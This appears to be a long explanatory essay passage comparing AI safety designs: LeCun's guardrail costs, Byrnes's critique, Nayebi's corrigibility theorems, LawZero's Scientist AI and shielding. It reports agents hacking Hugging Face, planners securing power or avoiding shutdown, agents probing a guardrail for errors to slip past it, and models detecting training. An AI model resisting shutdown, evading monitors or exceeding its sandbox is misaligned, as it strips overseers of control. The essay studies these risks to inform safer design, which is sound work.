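- Intrinsic cost: a fixed function that gives each state a number, which is high for states the system should avoid.
- Critic: a trained network that estimates how much intrinsic cost will follow later.
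- Configurator: adjusts the other parts for the task at hand.

A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and the critic learns from these records. Training shapes most of the system, but LeCun insists that neither learning nor outsiders may modify the intrinsic cost, because the system's behaviour could drift if they did.

To plan, the actor proposes actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. Starting from the current state s₀, the world model M predicts each later state from the one before:

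ŝₜ₊₁ = M(ŝₜ, aₜ), with ŝ₀ = s₀

The hat marks a prediction. The system then adds up the costs of the predicted states:

F = C(ŝ₁) + C(ŝ₂) + … + C(ŝ_T)

where C is the intrinsic cost plus the critic's estimate. The actor changes the actions to make F smaller and repeats this until it finds a cheap plan. It carries out only the first action or two, then observes the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers have long controlled machines this way, under the name model-predictive control. What LeCun adds is that the system learns its world model from data such as video.

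LeCun's design addresses safety through the cost. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) divides the objectives into a task objective, which measures how far the system is from its goal, and "immutable" guardrail objectives, which ensure safety. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives violations of hard-coded constraints as an example of what the intrinsic cost would penalise.

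LeCun prefers objectives to programmed behaviour because a system with an objective can adapt to unexpected conditions that can make a programmed behaviour wrong. This is a real advantage. For example, a high penalty for "the police receive false information" would cover emails and telephone calls as well as the form that Haiku filled in. But the designers would still have to define that state, and the system would have to predict it.

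### A robot, a shortcut and a person

Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a box without coming within one metre of anyone. All the numbers in this example are invented. The task cost is one point per second, and the guardrail adds 1,000 points if the robot comes too close to a person. The robot compares two routes:

| Route | Time | Predicted distance to nearest person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
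| Along the aisle | 20 s | 0.4 m | 20 + 1,000 = 1,020 |
| Around the shelves | 35 s | 4 m | 35 |

The robot goes around the shelves, as it should. The next day, someone is crouching behind a stack of boxes in the aisle. The world model predicts an empty aisle, so the direct route costs 20 points and the robot takes it. The person stands up, and the robot passes 0.3 metres away. The robot computed the same guardrail correctly on both days, but on the second day the prediction was wrong.

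If g(s) is true when a state s respects the guardrail, then the planner can enforce only the first of these statements:

for every predicted state ŝₜ: g(ŝₜ)

for every actual state sₜ: g(sₜ)

The second follows from the first only if the world model's predictions are accurate enough. The world model therefore serves as D, Jackson and Zave's assumptions about the world, except that the system learned these assumptions and no engineer wrote them down. Guaranteed Safe AI aims to address this problem with world models that people can verify.

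Two features of LeCun's design reduce the danger. The robot replans after every step or two, so it may see the person in time to stop. The world model is also meant to represent several possible futures. If it assigned a 5% chance to someone being in the aisle, the expected cost of the direct route would be 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 70 points, and the robot would go around. At 1%, the expected cost would be 30, and the robot would take the aisle despite the risk. LeCun lists how to represent such uncertainty as one of the essential open questions.

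The size of the penalty matters too. With a penalty of 10 points, the aisle's total cost on the first day would have been 30, and the robot would have taken that route despite predicting the breach. A penalty works as a prohibition only if it outweighs the most the system could gain from a breach. Designers can avoid the problem by making the guardrail a constraint, so the planner discards any plan with a predicted breach. They then need a fallback, such as stopping, for when no plan is left.

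LeCun's system can also bypass the guardrail. Because planning is slow, the system can train a faster network to imitate the planner's choices, then act directly on that network's output. In this reactive mode, which LeCun compares to quick, habitual thinking in humans, neither the world model nor the cost affects the choice of action. The robot then stays within the guardrail only as far as the imitation is accurate, which is the kind of assurance LeCun finds inadequate in fine-tuning. A final check on each action could restore part of the guarantee but would make the system somewhat slower.

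### What should the fixed cost contain?

A rule to stay one metre from a person is easy to write down. But in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody knows how to decide what belongs in the intrinsic cost of a system that could do scientific research or run a company. Byrnes studies this problem full-time and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work, so he is not objecting to the architecture itself.

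LeCun's paper suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost might include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes points out that each of these can lead a capable planner to act against the people in charge of it. If a low battery raises the cost and the world model predicts that people may refuse to recharge the robot, plans in which it secures its own power supply have a lower cost. Deleting those three terms would not solve the problem. A system whose only aim is to design a better solar cell can't do so once it is switched off, so its planner would also favour plans that keep it running.

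The paper also mentions costs that would make the system sociable, for instance by rewarding it for praise or for joy in people nearby. Byrnes suggests how one might program this, though he admits he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, praising the robot or in pain. A network trained on these scores and then frozen would become part of the intrinsic cost. But a robot could get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them morphine and heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes doesn't predict this exact outcome, but he sees no strong reason to expect the design to prevent something like it.

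"Submission to humans" is at least as hard to define as "empathy". A designer would have to decide whose orders count when two people disagree, and whether an order counts if the system talked someone into giving it. Even with a definition in words, the cost function would have to detect submission from a learned representation, because a person's free agreement, unlike battery charge, cannot be measured with a sensor.

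In the comments on the post, a reader pointed out that the cost would probably take such representations, rather than raw video, as its input. Byrnes replied that this might help the network to generalise but would make labelling harder. Someone may be physically comfortable but mentally distressed, and the right label depends on which of the two the representation encodes. He also asked how a fixed function can work if the representations keep changing as the system learns. If the numbers that encoded "person in pain" come to encode something else, the intrinsic cost no longer penalises pain, even though the function itself hasn't changed. Another reader proposed slowing down the learning until representations barely change between versions. That would probably work, but a system that learns so slowly would lack part of what LeCun wants from it. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in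 a modified form* suggests further changes to the architecture in reply to Byrnes (H-JEPA is LeCun's design for the world model).

### The critic and the configurator

Even if the intrinsic cost were perfect, the critic could still be wrong. The planner can look only a limited distance ahead, and it relies on the critic to estimate the cost of whatever happens later. The critic learns by comparing its estimates with the intrinsic costs stored in memory, so it has no direct evidence about situations unlike any the system has met or imagined. The critic in the CoinRun agents, for example, learned to assign high value to the wall at the end of the level, even though the reward was for the coin.

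Planning makes such errors worse because the planner looks for the lowest estimated cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planner compares 10,000 plans whose true costs lie between 50 and 100. The critic estimates 9,990 of them correctly and underestimates the other ten by 60 points. Those ten get estimates of 40 or less and the rest get at least 50, so the planner picks one of the ten, even though the critic was right about 99.9% of the plans. Byrnes likewise argues that a planner might find strange images that the frozen happiness-scoring network rates highly for no good reason.

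The configurator can weaken a guardrail without changing it. In LeCun's paper, the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + u_kIC_k(s)

The functions ICᵢ are fixed, but the configurator sets the weights uᵢ to suit the task. If it gave the warehouse guardrail a weight of 0.01, the penalty would fall from 1,000 points to 10, and the robot would take the aisle. LeCun warns that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make its guardrails hard to control. Designers could deny the configurator access to those weights, but it would still direct perception to the parts of a scene that matter for the task, and a guardrail about people has no effect if perception leaves them out. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

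### Turbojets and leaky sandboxes

LeCun replies to safety critics in general, usually by comparing AI with aviation. In 2023 he told an audience that asking then how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Fortune, 2023). Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a longer version, in which he expects "a process of iterative refinement" that may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but won't wipe out humanity. He accepts that it will be hard work.

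In a post quoted in the comments on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, LeCun also says that AI systems would not try to dominate people unless they were "specifically designed to do so." He adds that designers won't deploy a system if they can't make it safe.

The aviation comparison is a fair answer to people who call the problem unsolvable, but Byrnes is not one of them. He thinks people's occasional kindness is decent evidence that a solution exists, but he worries that researchers may learn to build the planner long before they know what cost function to give it. Jet engines became safe because engineers could test them, investigate crashes and ground a faulty model. The main disagreement is over whether AI developers will get similar warnings, and whether they will stop when they do. The claim that domination would need deliberate design is weaker, because Byrnes's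 battery example shows how a planner could resist control even if its cost function has no term for doing so.

LeCun was no less confident by October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he also had "zero concerns" about recent incidents with rogue agents, such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and called the incidents totally preventable, blaming people for building "leaky" sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents.

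He is right that a sound sandbox would have contained the agents whatever their goals were. But if the agents did what they were asked, the request differed from what OpenAI wanted, and a fixed objective can differ from its designers' intent in the same way. Eleven days later, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier case against fine-tuning.

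By April 2026, his company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to develop world models (Brown University, 2026). Its public statement, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails", but it doesn't specify the guardrails or describe how anyone would check them. The company names industrial process control among its first uses, and hard-wired objectives look much more promising there. A limit on the pressure in a tank is easy to state and a gauge can measure it, so engineers would mainly have to worry about whether the world model's predictions are accurate.

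### Five terms in a fixed order

Aran Nayebi goes further than LeCun in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) by writing out the objective and proving theorems about it. He aims only for corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down, and does not try to capture everything people value. Nate Soares and colleagues set out five criteria for corrigibility in 2015: the agent should shut down when asked, should not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, should not cause its own shutdown, should build only successors that also obey, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

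Nayebi first considers a game with a single round. The agent can disable its off switch and act, propose an action and wait for a person's answer, or shut itself down. Neither the agent nor the person sees the full state of the world. The agent's utility (the opposite of a cost) has five terms, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for either of the other moves.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
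3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for changing what the agent could still achieve for a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible actions.
5. Task: ordinary usefulness, limited to values between −B and B.

Strict priority means that a lower term never outweighs a higher one. Nayebi achieves this with a weighted sum, in which the weights α₁ to α₅ differ by large enough amounts. Waiting beats disabling the switch by 2 points on deference. At most, acting could gain 2 points on truthfulness, 1 on caution and 2B on the task, and it can gain nothing on switch access, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. Waiting is therefore always better if

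2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

The 10-point penalty in the warehouse failed to meet this condition. With similar conditions for the other terms, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and puts all of these ahead of the task. The result holds for every task utility within the limits, so a badly chosen task can't give the agent a reason to refuse shutdown. This is a guarantee about the agent's objective, which none of the networks in earlier sections could offer.

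The proof assumes that the first four terms are right. In the game, the three moves have labels, so scoring deference is trivial. An agent that operates a computer would need to recognise which of thousands of possible commands amount to acting without permission. Scoring truthfulness requires comparing the agent's statements, which are in a simple formal language, with the true state of the world, which neither the agent nor the person can fully see. Real systems would have to learn these terms from examples.

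Nayebi therefore proves a second theorem for learned terms. It assumes that the learned total utility differs from the true one by at most ε_model in every possible situation, and that the planner falls short of the best policy by at most ε_ctrl. Then

P(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where failure means not waiting, lying or causing an irreversible effect, and C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. Take the invented weights 2.9, 2, 1.7, 1.2 and 0.1, with B = 1 and the largest possible penalty for irreversible effects. C is then 2.5. With a perfect planner and an error of 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 10%. With an error of 0.1, the limit is 100%, which excludes nothing, even though 0.1 is less than 1% of the range of the total utility. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies the errors too.

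Requiring the error to be small in every situation is also much stricter than requiring a good average score on test data. A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that create successors. It limits the probability of a violation even when the errors in each term are small only on average (in mean square). Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of covering enough situations and generalising from them. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure to solve that problem. He also proves that if attackers can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified version will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

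Meeting the formal criteria is not always enough either. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an earlier attempt at such proofs, describes an agent that provably satisfies all five criteria but is still less corrigible than its designers would like.

An agent that accepts shutdown can still do harm, and Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. His agent does no harm on average if shutting down is harmless and the person always refuses permission to act when acting looks worse than stopping, given the information available. Someone who has to answer hundreds of requests for permission a day, as users of CaMeL might, is unlikely to refuse every time they should.

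## Scientist AI: a predictor meant to have no goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, wants to build an AI system that has no goals, whereas LeCun and Nayebi try to give a system the right ones. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit research institute in Montreal, to develop a design called Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the predictor assigns a probability of 0.05.

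The design responds to what Bengio calls implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. He thinks current training encourages it in two ways. A language model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the answers people like, which can teach the model to influence its judges, for instance by flattering them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out an alternative and a mathematical argument for its safety.

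Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal). LawZero wants a system with high intelligence but few affordances and little goal-directedness. Under this definition of goal-directedness, a classifier that learns how often things occur has no preference, but it acquires one if its developers give one class double weight in training.

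### Keeping claims apart from facts

The first stage, contextualization, rewrites every source as two kinds of records. It uses factual syntax for direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. It turns everything else into communication acts, which record who said what, where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards is false, but a record that the society made this claim on its website in 2025 is true, so the predictor can learn from it safely.

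The system treats the truth of the claim as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the observations. Whenever a record shows someone claiming X, the system has to consider "X is true" as part of the explanation.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let X be the statement that a drug lowers blood pressure, with an initial probability of 20%. A careful journal would report X with probability 90% if it were true and 30% if it were false. After one report,

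P(X | report) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

A second, independent journal of the same quality raises the probability to 69%. But an advertiser who would make the claim with 90% probability whether or not it was true leaves the probability at 20%, however many copies of the advertisement appear. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the sentence, whereas their predictor should only learn more about the people who write it.

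Nobody has finished the software for this stage. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but give no complete algorithm, and some statements will be hard to classify as fact or claim. The researchers list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact but would record scientific theories as claims, so someone has to decide when a theory has become a fact. If a fabricated measurement entered the data in factual syntax, the predictor would treat it as true.

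The predictor must also learn to take "X is true" literally. Research on ordinary language models suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), which reviews the evidence, describes the notion of truth inside such models as agreement with most of the training examples. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers showed models claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and tested the models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. As pre-training went on, the models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true. Models also mix up belief and fact. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) found that when a user states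 a false belief and a model is asked to confirm that the user holds it, the model often checks whether the belief is true instead.

These models learned from ordinary text, so the results do not refute LawZero's proposal, but they are a good reason to try separating claims from facts. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the ordinary meaning of "true" because it explains the data simply. A single fact about a drug can explain measurements, translations, arguments and contradictions from many sources. But "most experts would say X" is also a simple explanation, and it differs from "X is true" mainly where the experts are wrong. The predictor would have to learn the difference from the direct measurements in the data. Bengio and colleagues list this as an assumption to test.

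### Training towards the posterior

In the second stage, a neural network Q learns to estimate

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, and D_n is the dataset of n records. The prior P_0 gives the probabilities before any data and favours explanations with short descriptions. P_n is the Bayesian posterior, the probability calculated from the prior and the data in the same way as for the drug. Nobody can compute P_n exactly for statements about the whole world, so Q only approximates it. The training objective J measures how far Q is from P_n and equals zero only when they agree.

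Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available computing power, and not on the effects the answers will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because poor data lead to a poor posterior.

For difficult questions, a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, much like the steps of a proof. Q estimates the probability of each, and the system averages over several such sets. It can also show the steps to the user. Fornasiere and colleagues require Q to be neutral, but not the Explainer. Lean similarly separates an untrusted author from a trusted checker, but its kernel applies fixed rules, whereas Q is a trained network.

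### Releasing an answer through the guardrail

The third stage is ordinary code, called the Scaffold, which decides whether to release an answer. It asks the predictor how much the release would raise the chance of a harmful event H that the designers have chosen. It measures the increase in log-odds:

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | no release), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

If releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α, the system returns "noprediction" instead. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that telling the user this would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without the release were 1%, a figure chosen for illustration, the log-odds would rise by about 3.7.

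This rule assumes that silence is the safe choice, which may not be true for a doctor treating a poisoned patient. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. With α at 0.1, the rule would also allow fifty related answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.09, and together they might greatly increase the risk. The designers therefore have to check the whole series as well as each answer.

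They also have to choose H. Bengio and colleagues call this "an important and very difficult normative question" and do not answer it. They add that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

### Training that ignores consequences

Even a system that only makes predictions could learn to influence the world. LawZero compares this to a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and makes the prediction come true by throwing the game.

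To prevent this, LawZero requires consequence-invariant training, meaning that no update to the predictor, and no choice between versions of it, may depend on the actual, predicted or desired effects of the answers it gives in deployment. This requirement excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system is rewarded for the results of its actions.

LawZero's rule also excludes some practices that look harmless. Suppose developers compare two versions of a predictor that forecasts bank failures. One version's forecasts frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, so the banks fail and the forecasts come true. If the developers keep whichever version proved more accurate in use, they will keep the one that causes banks to fail. Under the rule, they may compare the versions only on data fixed in advance. They can add the later bank failures to the dataset for a new training run,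 but only as ordinary records.

The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on this ability. But training must not favour a predictor for the consequences its answers cause.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the rule. Let σ be a transformation that exchanges possible futures without changing the past or any probability in the prior, and let σQ be the predictor after the same exchange. Training must treat Q and σQ alike, so in particular

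J(Q) = J(σQ)

In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and each published forecast influences its next move. If swapping left and right leaves a predictor unchanged, it cannot steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because its mirror image, which is the same predictor, would steer it to −5. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, and the researchers acknowledge this gap. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly violate it. The rule therefore removes one reason for a predictor to learn to steer, but it does not rule out that a trained predictor will do so.

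LawZero describes Scientist AI as "safe by design". Bengio and colleagues say that their safety argument rests on how they represent the data and on the training procedure, and they expect the network architectures of current language models to work. If it were trained on ordinary text and rewarded for approval, the same network could become an ordinary assistant. Only a few protections are structural, such as the guardrail and the lack of any memory that the predictor can write to between queries. The main safety claim is that training is very unlikely to produce weights that make the predictor dangerous, which is not an architectural guarantee.

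### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. They judge this by the posterior P_n. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss J, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. The bound uses two quantities:

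- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

The theorem applies at every step of training:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction is at most R_shell at the start and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell later. The overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

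As an invented example, suppose R_shell is 10⁻⁹, so that at most one in a billion random predictors in any band is dangerous. If C_bad is 10³, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻⁶. If C_bad is 10⁹, the upper bound is 1, which holds for any probability and so gives no assurance. The theorem does not determine either factor, so its usefulness depends on the arguments that they are small.

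### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users over 100 critical turns each, the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 replies, all in the dangerous direction. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

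They say the theorem does not assume independence, which would be a poor assumption because one network makes all 10,000 judgements with the same weights. If it had never learned to recognise slow manipulation, it could get them all wrong. If one in a thousand predictors in some band had this blind spot and was dangerous because of it, R_shell would be at least 10⁻³.

An appendix drops the independence assumption and instead treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension per query. In another invented example, there are a million queries, 10,000 of them matter for H, and a dangerous predictor needs half of its squared error to fall on those 10,000. If all directions were equally likely, the average share would be 1%, and the appendix's formula puts the chance of reaching 50% below e⁻⁸⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. But Bengio and colleagues warn that the chance can be much higher if the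 harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors with the same loss commonly vary, which could include a shared blind spot.

The argument about C_bad is that training receives no signal about harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. This is reasonable, but training can produce a strong tendency that no reward signal explains, like the CoinRun agents' tendency to move right. But moving right is much simpler than deceiving a guardrail thousands of times.

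Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm the estimate. Sampling is also hard in the bands that training eventually reaches, which matter most, because a network with random weights will almost never predict well enough to fall in them.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result that does not assume C_bad is small. As computing power grows without limit, Q approaches P_n, so the system becomes safe if the posterior behind its guardrail is safe. This result does not guarantee that a predictor is safe after any particular amount of training.

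The different parts of the case have very different support:

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound follows if C_bad limits what training can do | Proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued |
| "X is true" acquires its intended meaning | Assumed, with arguments |
| The guardrail is safe when it uses the exact posterior | Assumed, or checked for each use |
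| The data keep claims apart from facts | Required, without a finished algorithm |
| Training is consequence-invariant | Required, and hard to test from behaviour |

### What the guarantee leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and not as an absolute guarantee. It concerns only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude:

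- misuse by people who deploy an honest predictor to do harm
- honest, uncoordinated errors due to too little data or computing
- hazards that the posterior fails to recognise because the data contain too little about them
- a prior or dataset that someone has designed to steer the predictor
- adversarial queries and prompt injection
- agents built on top of the predictor
- several predictors that interact

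Some of these risks are hard to separate. Suppose the guardrail monitors an untrusted agent and mistakenly approves one harmful action in 10,000. That may be acceptable if the agent proposes few such actions. But if it tries 10,000 different ones and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. By searching, the agent can find the guardrail's honest errors and use them to get past it, much as a planner finds the plans that a critic underestimates.

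LawZero expects some resistance to prompt injection, because its system would record "ignore all previous instructions" only as words that somebody wrote. But ASIDE also marked text by its source, and its networks still followed some of the commands in the data. An attacker might also target the software that does the marking.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A forecast can change the event it describes, and sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if the predictor announces 20%, and a 99% chance if it announces 99%, because depositors panic. Both announcements satisfy

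q = Q(bank fails | the system announces q)

A predictor trained on how its forecasts turn out would do better by announcing 99%, since it would then almost always be right.

Bengio and colleagues avoid this by training the predictor only on questions of the form "if you announced q, what would happen?" The outcome of a real announcement never feeds back into the same training run. The Scaffold then chooses between consistent answers by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. Moving the choice out of the trained weights is an improvement, but it requires accurate answers about announcements the system never makes. Fornasiere and colleagues call this requirement "an open problem".

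### Hidden optimisers and unspoken knowledge

A more familiar worry in AI safety is an inner optimiser, a process inside a trained network that pursues its own objective. Such a process might make accurate predictions to keep the network in use, and false ones only when they serve that objective.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor that matches the posterior exactly cannot give such false answers. Before training reaches that point, an inner optimiser could cause serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of errors, and the bound covers such patterns whatever causes them. That is correct, but the strength of the bound still depends on the sizes of R_shell and C_bad. Someone who expects training to favour inner optimisers is in effect predicting a large C_bad.

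In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to make a model report what it internally represents as true. Suppose a thief steals a painting and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera. A model that predicts the camera's images may represent the theft internally. But if its developers trained it on answers from people who saw only the images, it may have learned to answer that the painting is still there. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* notes that existing models' outputs sometimes conflict with the truth they encode internally.

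Scientist AI is partly an attempt to solve this problem. We can ask it whether "the painting is in the room" is true, rather than what a guard would say. The Explainer has to state the facts behind an answer in ordinary language, and Q has to give them consistent probabilities. During training, these statements must help explain the data, so an explanation that only sounds good should increase the loss.

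Bengio and colleagues accept that this is a partial solution. The network may contain knowledge it cannot express in statements, and an inner optimiser could in principle produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Readable steps can also carry hidden information, as when the concept "young" encoded a basketball team. The researchers say their guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because dangerous distortions would still have to be coordinated. They therefore rely on the bound here too.

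### Will it work, and in time?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay about an earlier version of the proposal, objects that a good scientist has to act, because correlations in a dataset don't reveal what causes what, and a system that can't experiment would fall behind one that can. A commenter replied that an AI can learn much about causes from the order of events and from what people write about them. The essayist answered that this would make it an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

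The objection is overstated in theory, because a dataset can include the results of other people's experiments, and the 2026 paper also lets the Scaffold run searches and use tools. The objection is more convincing in practice, because choosing one's own experiments is often faster. The essay also warns that a safe predictor asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold that answer if the designers' definition of H covers it.

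In an interview recorded in April 2026, Robert Wiblin told Bengio that critics had two other doubts. They think the method may be less sound in practice than in theory, and they expect it to arrive too late because the leading companies are advancing so quickly and spending so much. Bengio replied that LawZero can reuse most of the data and techniques behind current models, and that a predictor would be useful early on as a guardrail for other companies' agents. He conceded that success isn't guaranteed, but thinks the stakes justify trying several approaches. When Wiblin asked why companies weren't investing if the method might also make AI more capable, Bengio said that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements.

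Cost is a serious obstacle. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, and a frontier model would need billions. It would be cheaper to start from an existing language model and train it further on contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues think such experiments could provide useful evidence, but their own predictor starts from random weights, because an existing model may already have learned human drives from its training text. Part of the safety argument would therefore not apply to the cheaper version.

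There is still no experimental evidence for the full design. The July 2026 paper proposes tests but reports no trained predictor. The experimental work on LawZero's research page in late November examined existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. When researchers disturbed a model's internal activity on one sentence, the model could often identify which sentence it was. One of the disturbances, dropout, is common in training, so a model might be able to use it to detect that it is being trained. This work is relevant to AI safety, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI works. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

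The predictor's first use would be to estimate the harm from other systems' actions and block any action whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which would help if the predictor were wrong. Guaranteed Safe AI would also use a model of the world to screen an agent's actions, but one that people can verify.

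Bengio then wants to build an agent from the same predictor. The agent would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose accordingly. The agent would therefore have two goals that people gave it, even if the predictor had none. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics can show that such an agent is safe, but the July paper does not cover this.

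## Guaranteed Safe AI and the British research programme

The guardrail in Scientist AI would judge an agent's actions with a model of the world stored in a network's weights, where nobody can inspect it directly. Bengio had earlier helped to propose a stricter approach, called Guaranteed Safe AI, in which experts can read the model and a small program can check a proof that an action is safe (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*). An older and simpler related method, the shield, stops a learning agent from taking unsafe actions and is small enough to work through by hand.

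### A shield for a water tank

An agent that learns by trial and error will make errors, which is a problem if one of them can flood a room. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to learn a schedule that saves energy. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, so there is something to learn. But the designers do know what must not happen:

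- The tank, which holds 100 litres, must never overflow or run dry.
- After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three steps of one second each, to limit wear.

This is the specification. The designers also have a model of the environment, in which an open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a step and users draw off between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent wants to open the valve when the tank holds L litres. In the worst case, water flows in at the full rate for three steps while nobody draws any off. The tank does not overflow as long as

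L + 3 × 2 ≤ 100, so L ≤ 94

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres. (Alshiekh and colleagues require the level to stay below 100, so their limit is 93.) The agent may close the valve only if three steps of outflow would not empty the tank, which requires at least 4 litres, counting in whole litres.

For more complicated systems, a computer finds these limits by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. It marks every state that violates the specification, then every state from which the environment could force the agent into a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more states to mark. The shield permits an action only if it leads to an unmarked state whatever the environment does next. If a car is driving towards a cliff, the marked states include those in which it is too late to brake, so the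 shield makes the car brake before it reaches them. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can let the agent choose and then replace any unsafe action with a safe one. With the second method, the shield always intervenes, so the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, and the shield has to stay in place after training.

The overflow rule has a short proof. Let r be the number of steps for which the valve still has to stay open, and define

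B = level + 2r

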